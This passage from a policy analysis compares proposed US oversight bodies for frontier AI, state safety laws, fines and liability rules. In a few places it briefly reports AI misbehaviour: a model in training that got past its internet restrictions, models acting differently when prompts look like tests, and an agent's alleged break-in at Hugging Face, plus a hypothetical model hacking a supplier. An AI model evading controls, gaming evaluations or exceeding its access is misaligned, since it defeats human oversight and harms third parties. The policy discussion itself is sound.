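| Stronger CAISI | Unclear; the director would report to a Cabinet official | Congress | Tests before release, but not a ban | The developer, by releasing anyway |
| Aviation-style agency | Unclear | Unclear | A halt to a release, or its reversal | Courts |
| Industry-funded standards body | Unclear | Mostly the companies | Nothing at first; later, a required pass | An unnamed federal overseer |
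| US-led forum | Unclear; governments and experts would take part | Unclear | Conditions on access to the technology | Probably Washington, in practice |

The plans explain what powers the proposed bodies would have much better than they explain who would appoint the people running them. This is a serious gap, because whoever picks a body's director can change how it behaves without amending its rules.

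### CAISI in 2026

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI permanent by law and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Congress would control its budget. Its director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet official, and so would be under the administration's control. The White House would coordinate help from other agencies.

The administration has already used its control over CAISI. In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman would be acting director. Raman also runs CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

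CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to an Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to please the industry, and others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of the plans use the old name.

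CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million by including half of a $10 million government loan, and estimates that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

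Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent, H.R. 9363, would give it $20 million a year. He thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, including computing, $20 million would pay for 40 people and $100 million for 200. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also told Congress that CAISI needs more resources.

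Transformer reports that CAISI's staff include some of the strongest technical people in Washington, but that nobody in government or the AI companies has to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the June shutdown, with little effect on the decision. Two people familiar with its work said that testing had continued as usual, which is hard to reconcile with the stop-work order that Hyperdimensional described, unless the order covered only some activities. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

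A law could fix CAISI's budget and make the center harder to abolish. H.R. 9363 would do both to some extent, but making CAISI permanent would not stop a president from replacing its director.

Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with telling a large American company that its product is dangerous. The Department of Energy has more experience with national security and already has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. A move would change which Cabinet official could overrule the director, but that official would still answer to the president.

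### How aviation certification works

In the June essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework, Amodei argued for regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. Models would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse a release. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run the tests.

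The president appoints the FAA's administrator for a five-year term, with the Senate's consent. Boeing and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply to a new airliner and how Boeing will show that the design meets them. Boeing then produces the analyses and runs the tests. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate approving the design, and it can ground the aircraft later.

Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of checking aircraft, and Boeing has a unit of its own employees who review and approve parts of its designs on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need a far larger staff without them, but Boeing pays their salaries.

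The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the dangers of this. The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld important information and that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient". In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result, but the FAA did not hear of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

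In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing's documents described MCAS in pieces, so the FAA never assessed it as a whole, and that the agency had too few specialists overseeing Boeing. In January 2020, an official advisory committee found the FAA's delegation system sound and worth keeping, though in need of improvement. Congress kept delegation too, but in December 2020 it required companies to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA more say over who acts on its behalf, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those people.

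Amodei's private evaluators would not work for the company they examined, so his plan avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in Boeing's arrangement. Heron's maker might still choose and pay them, though. The 737 MAX also shows that a regulator can delegate so much that it no longer knows what to ask. An AI agency would need enough experts of its own to notice when a company had described a dangerous system in harmless-looking pieces.

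Aircraft are easier to certify than AI models. For airliners, regulators expect a failure that would cause a catastrophe to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that rate from the known failure rates of parts. Nobody has a similar way to calculate the chance that Heron will help someone build a weapon. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, a problem that aircraft inspectors don't face. And while the FAA can ground a type of aircraft, recalling a model may not stop people from running copies they have already downloaded.

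Foreign regulators were a useful check on the FAA. After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. If one agency approved AI models for the whole world, no other regulator could correct it so quickly.

### The board in Hassabis's plan

Hassabis proposes a federally overseen body with "a board that includes independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". A board of 15 with three independent experts and one open-source representative would satisfy this wording, even if AI companies held the other 11 seats. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, based on an interview, reported a stronger proposal in which he envisioned a majority-independent board, with Turing Award winners alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects.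 TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* repeats this.

Hassabis may well want a majority of independent members, as the interview suggests, but his published plan does not include a commitment to one. A majority would also mean little if the companies nominated those members, and the plan does not specify who would choose them.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and members fund FINRA through fees. Its by-laws require more public governors than industry ones, and member firms elect some of the industry governors.

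The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency with its own experts, oversees FINRA. Most of FINRA's rules need SEC approval, and the SEC can change FINRA's rules or remove a FINRA governor for misconduct. Firms can appeal a FINRA penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

Hassabis does not name an equivalent of the SEC to oversee his proposed body, which would have far fewer members than FINRA. If the body cost $200 million a year and 3,000 firms shared that equally, each would pay about $67,000, and losing one would barely affect the budget. With only five AI companies, each would pay $40 million and could threaten to cut the budget by a fifth by leaving. Congress could remove that threat by making payment compulsory.

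FINRA also deals mostly with misconduct that investigators can reconstruct from trading records, and cheated customers can often get their money back. An AI standards body would have to predict which models are dangerous, and compensation would do little to repair the harm from a pandemic.

### How much power a private body may have

American courts limit how much government power a private body can use on its own. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised system in which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

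The most relevant recent case is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine, a small Utah brokerage, to stop certain practices. FINRA later accused the firm of disobeying and began a fast-track case to expel it. An expulsion could have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The court reasoned that an expelled firm could go out of business while waiting for review. The ruling was preliminary and applied only to expulsion, leaving FINRA's other powers in place.

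If Congress required models to pass the standards body's tests and Heron failed, its maker could argue that a private organisation had shut the model out of the US market before any official had looked at the evidence. Stopping one product is less severe than expelling a firm, so *Alpine* does not settle whether that argument would succeed. But a careful law would make a refusal take effect only when a federal official confirmed it, perhaps within three days. The official would need enough expertise to disagree with the standards body, or the confirmation would be a formality.

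Courts have not settled how far this principle goes. Appeals courts disagreed in 2023 and 2024 about the enforcement powers of a private authority that regulates horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone-subsidy programme in which a private company does much of the calculation, because the company only advises and a federal agency makes the decisions.

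Congress could instead make the standards body part of the government, but then the president would probably gain more control over it. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the members of a board overseeing company auditors as government officers and struck down part of their protection against dismissal. Congress would therefore struggle to design a body that could refuse models on its own authority and stay independent of the president.

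A purely voluntary body avoids the problem of delegated government power, but antitrust law still applies to it. Around 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential private building code and vote to keep a plastic rival out of it. The plastic product lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the scheme from antitrust law. Hassabis wants his proposed body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Without a law authorising it, such an agreement between competitors could also face an antitrust challenge.

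### The companies' own standards authority

Hassabis wanted his proposed body to begin work before the end of 2026. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI also promised in its AI policy agenda to work on industry standards "with or without government support".

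Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has explained what it could do to a company that ignored its standards. The three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create a public-private regulator failed to win enough support in the administration. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

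Without oversight from a body like the SEC, the authority would lack the part of the FINRA model that makes private regulation accountable to the public. If it gave Heron a failing grade, its only sanctions might be bad publicity and expelling Heron's maker from an organization the company had helped to found. The authority could still be useful, especially if it got rival companies to report incidents in the same format.

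The working group has considered several well-known people as leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. It was still debating whether the authority should run tests itself, since some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources. By early December, the three companies had apparently not announced a launch or a chief executive.

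CAISI is the only one of the four bodies in operation, and it has neither the money nor the legal role that OpenAI proposed for it. Congress has not created an aviation-style agency, and the White House accord relies on the companies to police themselves.

### Altman's international forum

Altman and other AI executives discussed an international forum with G7 leaders over lunch in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Two weeks later, Altman set out the idea in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would bring together government representatives, independent experts and others. It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

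OpenAI sees this as an addition to a stronger CAISI. Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a federal law would give the United States a foundation for leading the international effort.

Axios likened the plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Member countries fund the IAEA, and a board of 35 of them oversees it. Its inspectors enter nuclear sites under agreements each country has signed. If a country breaks its agreement, the board can report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

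Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and check it against a country's records, but a thief or an employee can copy a model's weights without removing anything, so an inspector may find nothing missing. The IAEA has no product to withhold, while Altman's forum would rely on access to American models. That would give Washington and the models' makers a lot of influence over who counts as following the rules. A country that saw Fable become unavailable overnight might also doubt the promise of access.

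Brookings argues that the G7 should make any AI standard enforceable, and points to two financial precedents. National regulators enforce the international Basel III rules on bank capital, and countries that ignore money-laundering rules risk being blacklisted and cut off from financial markets. An AI forum could work similarly if each member required its cloud companies to refuse models that had not met the standard.

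Governments have so far mostly made statements. Twenty-one countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September. King Charles presented AI principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, and executives from the main American companies attended. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not designed to shape future regulation. Hassabis, the principles' most prominent supporter, stopped running Google's AI efforts in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy. Britain's prime minister will outline his own plans at a G20 meeting later in December.

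### Would the companies capture their regulator?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them.

The cost of compliance lends his argument some support. If following the rules costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million spends 4%. Khan compares audits and pre-release tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes able to compete with the leaders. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many of the labs' worries about safety are sincere,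 but notes that cheaper rivals threaten their business.

Hassabis and Anthropic would both exempt smaller developers, which protects most start-ups until they near the frontier. Meta and Nvidia, two of the largest companies in the industry, oppose the rules, which also makes it harder to argue that the rules are a plot by incumbents. However, a company can be sincerely concerned and still gain commercially from the rules, so the companies' motives matter less than whether the rules ever delay a model from one of the founding companies.

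Companies could also capture an oversight body by funding it. Hassabis wants industry funding because testing needs expensive computers and people whom the labs also want to hire, and CAISI's $10 million shows that a publicly funded body can be very small. A levy fixed by law in proportion to revenue would provide the money without letting a company threaten to withhold it.

Separating the staff is harder because any evaluator will have to hire people from the labs. OpenAI's blueprint proposes temporary tours of duty in government but, as Khan notes, does not mention safeguards. For example, Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes are both reported candidates for the new authority's scientific adviser. Christiano used to work at OpenAI, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and has a senior role at CAISI. Barnes runs METR, so if she took the job, she would need to stay out of any decision on certifying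 METR as an auditor. Neither case implies wrongdoing, and the working group may not have contacted some of the people on the list.

Refusing to hire anyone from the labs would be worse because it would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. The White House's removal of Burns also suggests that officials can use a candidate's former employer as a political test. Disclosure and cooling-off rules like those suggested for private evaluators would deal with most of the problem with fewer drawbacks.

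### Chinese and open-weight developers

Under Hassabis's plan, foreign developers that refused testing would eventually lose access to the US market. This might persuade a Chinese company that sells access to its models in America to accept testing. A developer that gives its weights away has much less to lose, because it earns little directly from American users.

The Chinese government could also see submitting a model as dangerous. The standards body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, so a Chinese developer would give a rival government its model up to a month before customers got it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* says it is unclear why foreign companies would agree to this. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States.

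OpenAI has been more open to including China than the phrase "US-led" suggests. In May, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said countries including China could take part in a global body, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). But access to American models is a weak incentive for a country with capable models of its own. Chips might be a stronger one, though Amodei wants tighter controls on selling them to China and OpenAI reportedly supports restrictions too.

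Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the best downloadable models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If an American regulator refused to approve Heron because of a dangerous ability, a model with a similar ability might be free to download about four months later. The estimate is an average, so the gap for any particular ability could be much longer or shorter. Software companies could use those four months to fix the flaws Heron had found. The delay would help much less against a biological weapon, because governments can't develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

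A narrower agreement might attract more countries than any of the four bodies. The American and Chinese governments could each use an agreed method to test whether their own companies' models can help make biological weapons, then share the results but not the models. Each would have to trust the other's testers to some extent. But a pandemic would threaten both countries, so neither would gain much from passing a model it knew could help start one.

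## Penalties, liability and the power to rewrite the rules

American states already have some rules that an overseer could enforce against Heron's maker, and they took most of them from AI companies. California requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. If Heron's maker promises in its framework to test every model for biological risks, skipping the test breaks state law, even though no legislator chose the test.

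This lets a state regulate quickly without writing its own technical standards. It also lets the company draft and later revise the rule that applies to it.

### What the three state laws require

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments in March that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the yearly independent audit the main way Illinois goes beyond the other two states.

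SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this, though it has a defence if it spoke reasonably and in good faith.

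All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Kaplan, the computing threshold could exclude most of this year's Claude models.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
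| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who sues for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
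| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes, for safety staff | No | Yes, for safety staff, with some cover for all employees |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority in any of the three states.

All three laws define an incident narrowly. Under them, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. A California Legislature analysis shows that legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm while revising the bill. In June, Anthropic proposed a better definition, which would make any unauthorised copying of the weights reportable.

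A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count before anyone is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's September incident, in which a model in training got past its internet restrictions, might not meet those conditions. The public may never find out how companies interpret them, because the reports are confidential and California will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

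### Who can safely report a breach

An attorney general has little chance of discovering from outside that a company skipped an internal test, so enforcement depends heavily on employees.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that anyone who uses the channel is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation, and that companies must remind these employees of their rights every year. But according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a court can order only injunctions and attorneys' fees, so the act itself offers no compensation to someone whose career has suffered.

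Legislators also dropped contractors from California's protections. A contractor who spends a month attacking Heron's safeguards may understand them better than most of the staff, but would take a bigger risk by speaking up. Anthropic's June framework would protect contractors as well as employees.

New York's final act has no whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the broadest protection of the three. It sets similar rules for safety staff and amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation against any employee who reports a violation in good faith.

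Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act, then called the Great American AI Act, protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. A company can do something extremely dangerous without breaking any law, particularly when its main legal duty is to follow a document it wrote itself. Illinois and California also protect safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public.

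### Why a vague promise is safer to make

SB 53's penalty clause covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2026), so the clause's effect depends on how the developer words its promises.

Suppose Heron's maker writes that it will run the student trial before every release, and will not release a model that helps more than 10 extra students in a hundred. If it skips the trial, or releases a model that helped 12, the attorney general has a fairly simple case. A rival that writes that it may consider human trials where appropriate can skip every trial and argue that none was appropriate. SB 53 requires only that companies describe how they approach danger thresholds, and both have done so, but the one that made the clearer promise has taken on more legal risk.

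Bullock gives xAI as an example of a company that complies with SB 53 through a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand more. New York may have slightly more room to do so, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject and authorises a state office to write further rules. Bullock doubts that a financial regulator in New York can use that power very rigorously against software companies based in California.

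The best evidence on the wording comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and responds to risks, and who is in charge. The researchers published the passage and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores (12 × 65).

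Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. The typical company could therefore triple its score by copying promises its rivals have already made, but large parts of the list were missing from every company's framework.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

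These scores rate companies' documents, and don't show how carefully a company tests its models or whether it follows its framework. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, without judging how well it would work, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment. They also held a young industry to standards that other industries had decades to develop. The frameworks they scored predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the separate compliance documents that companies wrote for SB 53, so new scores could be quite different. Enforcement depends on the text, though, and Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to tell from it whether a company had kept its commitments.

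### Changing the promise

SB 53 requires a company to review its framework every year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois copied this rule.

Heron helped 12 extra students in a hundred, above its maker's limit of ten. The company raises the limit to 20 on Monday and releases Heron, which now passes, on Tuesday. It has until the following month to publish and explain the new limit. The summary of test results released with the model might reveal the change sooner. But none of the three laws lets an official reject the explanation, so a weak one may still satisfy the law.

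There are good reasons to let companies revise their frameworks. Tests go out of date, and a company that discovers its limit was too generous should be able to lower it immediately. A law could allow that and still require notice before a company relaxes a limit.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that six companies' frameworks referred in some way to the risk from competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The clearest clauses let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards. A company whose compliance document contains such a clause can use it and still be following its framework.

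OpenAI attached the most conditions to changing its safeguards in response to a rival. Under its April 2025 framework, it would have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind warned in a February 2025 version of its policy that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a similar idea for security.

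The reasoning behind the clauses is that if anyone can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, guarding Heron against the same request may be a heavy burden on its maker and protect nobody. But Heron's maker would first have to know that the rival's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to establish these things even about their own models, and that rivals keep some of their safeguards secret.

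The total risk can also grow when one more company relaxes, because more people will be using a poorly guarded model and an attacker can combine two models that have different strengths. If five companies relax in turn and each adds 10% to the existing risk, the total rises by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61), even though each company could truthfully say that it had made little difference.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, took this reasoning much further. Under the previous version, Anthropic promised to hold a model back if the required safeguards were not ready, with an exception if competitors were reckless. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved some of the most demanding safeguards into the second group. The clearest remaining commitment to delay applied if Anthropic had a significant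 lead and the risk of catastrophe was also significant.

Kaplan explained that one company stopping would not help anyone if its competitors carried on. Anthropic also argued that tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not achieve the strongest security without government help. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

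Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would do limited good. But its old promise to pause mattered mainly because it would have applied even when keeping it hurt the company. If all the leading companies adopted the new condition, only the one in front would have to pause, and in a close race no company's lead would be large enough to require it. The rewritten policy has improved openness, because its regular risk reports have let METR challenge Anthropic's reasoning in public.

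SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. The company keeps its legal commitments in a separate compliance document, so the change did not necessarily affect anything California could enforce.

### A federal minimum for frameworks

Congress could address both vague promises and shrinking ones by deciding what every framework must contain. Bullock thinks this would be one of the main advantages of a federal law. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks, so xAI could no longer have complied with a few general paragraphs.

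*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is more detailed. A regulator would set minimum standards for five kinds of risk, including automated AI research and large-scale manipulation. Each company would still write its own framework, but would have to express its thresholds as test results or model behaviour, explain why its tests were good enough, and state the conditions under which it would stop. Government examiners would judge both whether the framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it.

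ARI would also bar the regulator from ever accepting a lower margin of safety than before, though it could replace a safeguard with a cheaper one if the science improved. This would prevent Heron's maker from simply raising its limit on Monday. The rule would be hard to apply, however, because somebody has to measure the margin. SaferAI found that no company had properly defined how much risk it accepts, so the regulator would have to settle that before it could tell whether a change lowered the margin.

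Critics usually object that minimum standards go out of date or turn into a checklist. ARI answers the first objection with regular updates and an expiry date nine years after enactment. The bigger problem is that minimum standards are only as demanding as the officials who write them. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, but argues that the legal powers would still be worth having in case political attitudes changed.

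### What a broken promise costs

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. If Heron's maker earned $36.5 billion a year, it would earn that back in about 14 minutes. The smallest company that the fines cover, with annual revenue of $500 million, would need only about 18 hours.

The California Legislature's analysis records a cut in the state's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's amendments also cut its maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one $3 million, down from $30 million.

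A company could face several fines at once because the fines apply "per violation". The laws have no rule for counting violations. If Heron's maker skips one test on ten versions of a model, a court might find one violation or ten. The table assumes ten violations for the state laws.

| Penalty | Calculation | Maximum | Time for Heron's maker to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10 × $1 million | $10 million | 2.4 hours |
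| New York or Illinois | $1 million + (9 × $3 million) | $28 million | 6.7 hours |
| New York before the amendments | $10 million + (9 × $30 million) | $280 million | 2.8 days |
| June federal draft, one violation lasting 90 days | 90 × $1 million | $90 million | 21.6 hours |
| A fine of 1% of revenue | 1% × $36.5 billion | $365 million | 3.7 days |
| European Union | 3% × $36.5 billion | $1.1 billion | 11 days |

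The federal figure comes from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which explains that the June draft counted each day of a violation as a separate violation. The forum thought the draft might still be weaker than the state laws, because those laws have no clear daily cap and a state could pursue several violations from the same day. The federal draft would be much tougher on a single long-running breach.

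Anthropic proposes penalties that increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. It gives no rate, so the 1% in the table is only an illustration. The EU's AI Act caps fines for makers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even the European fine might not deter a company in a hurry. If each day of delay would cost Heron's maker $50 million, skipping a month-long test would save it $1.5 billion. With a one-in-four chance that the regulator proves the breach, the expected EU fine is about $274 million. At those odds, the fine would have to reach $6 billion, or 16% of the company's yearly revenue, to cancel out the savings.

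The American fines add very little to companies' other reasons to obey. A lawsuit by a state could frighten customers and make embarrassing documents public, and most executives do not want to break the law. The main use of the fines may be to let an attorney general establish officially that a company broke its word. Where a breach could lead to a catastrophe, regulators would need the power to stop the model.

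### Lawsuits after a model causes harm

The fines go to the state, so anyone a model injures has to bring their own lawsuit. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits over violations of their acts, but neither act affects other legal claims. A victim would usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the company failed to take reasonable care.

A safe harbour would protect a company from such claims if it had followed specified rules, giving companies a strong reason to comply and some certainty about their obligations. But if the rule is "follow your own framework", a company could set the terms of its own immunity. OpenAI's June blueprint rejects blanket safe harbours. Anthropic and ARI go slightly further and would not let compliance create even a presumption that a company had acted properly.

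Khan criticizes the OpenAI plan for leaving companies liable without defining the standard of care, the level of caution a court should expect. Suppose Heron, acting on its own, breaks into a supplier's network and does $500 million of damage. A better monitoring system would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of this from 2% to 1%, reducing expected damage by $5 million. A court comparing these figures could well find the company careless for not buying the system. Heron's maker might reply that no competitor had such a system and that CAISI had not recommended one. Unless Congress defines the standard, judges and juries will set it after the damage is done, and it may differ between states.

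The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. If courts read this as strict liability, the supplier would not have to prove carelessness. Heron's maker would still buy the monitoring system, because it saves more than it costs. The maker would also be liable for the remaining 1% chance of harm, which amounts to $5 million in expected damages. That would give it a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of yet.

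This suits cases where a model does something its developer never wanted. It would be less useful if a terrorist used Heron to design a weapon, because the harmful action would be the terrorist's.

Courts may clarify some of this before Congress does. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over July's break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case will test how far existing law applies when AI agents harm another business without being told to. A ruling on what OpenAI should have foreseen could matter more to other developers than a $1 million fine.

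### Which state laws would survive

OpenAI wants a single national standard that would displace state laws on frontier safety. Until Congress passes one, it encourages states to copy one another, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". In July, Lehane said OpenAI hoped the state laws would all include published frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. Lehane also argued that states should leave highly technical reviews and national security decisions to federal experts.

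The argument about expertise is good because no state has access to classified information about weapons. The complaint about conflicting laws is weaker for now, because the three existing laws share most of their wording. A company that can report an incident within 72 hours will meet all three ordinary deadlines. The dispute is mainly about laws that states have not passed yet.

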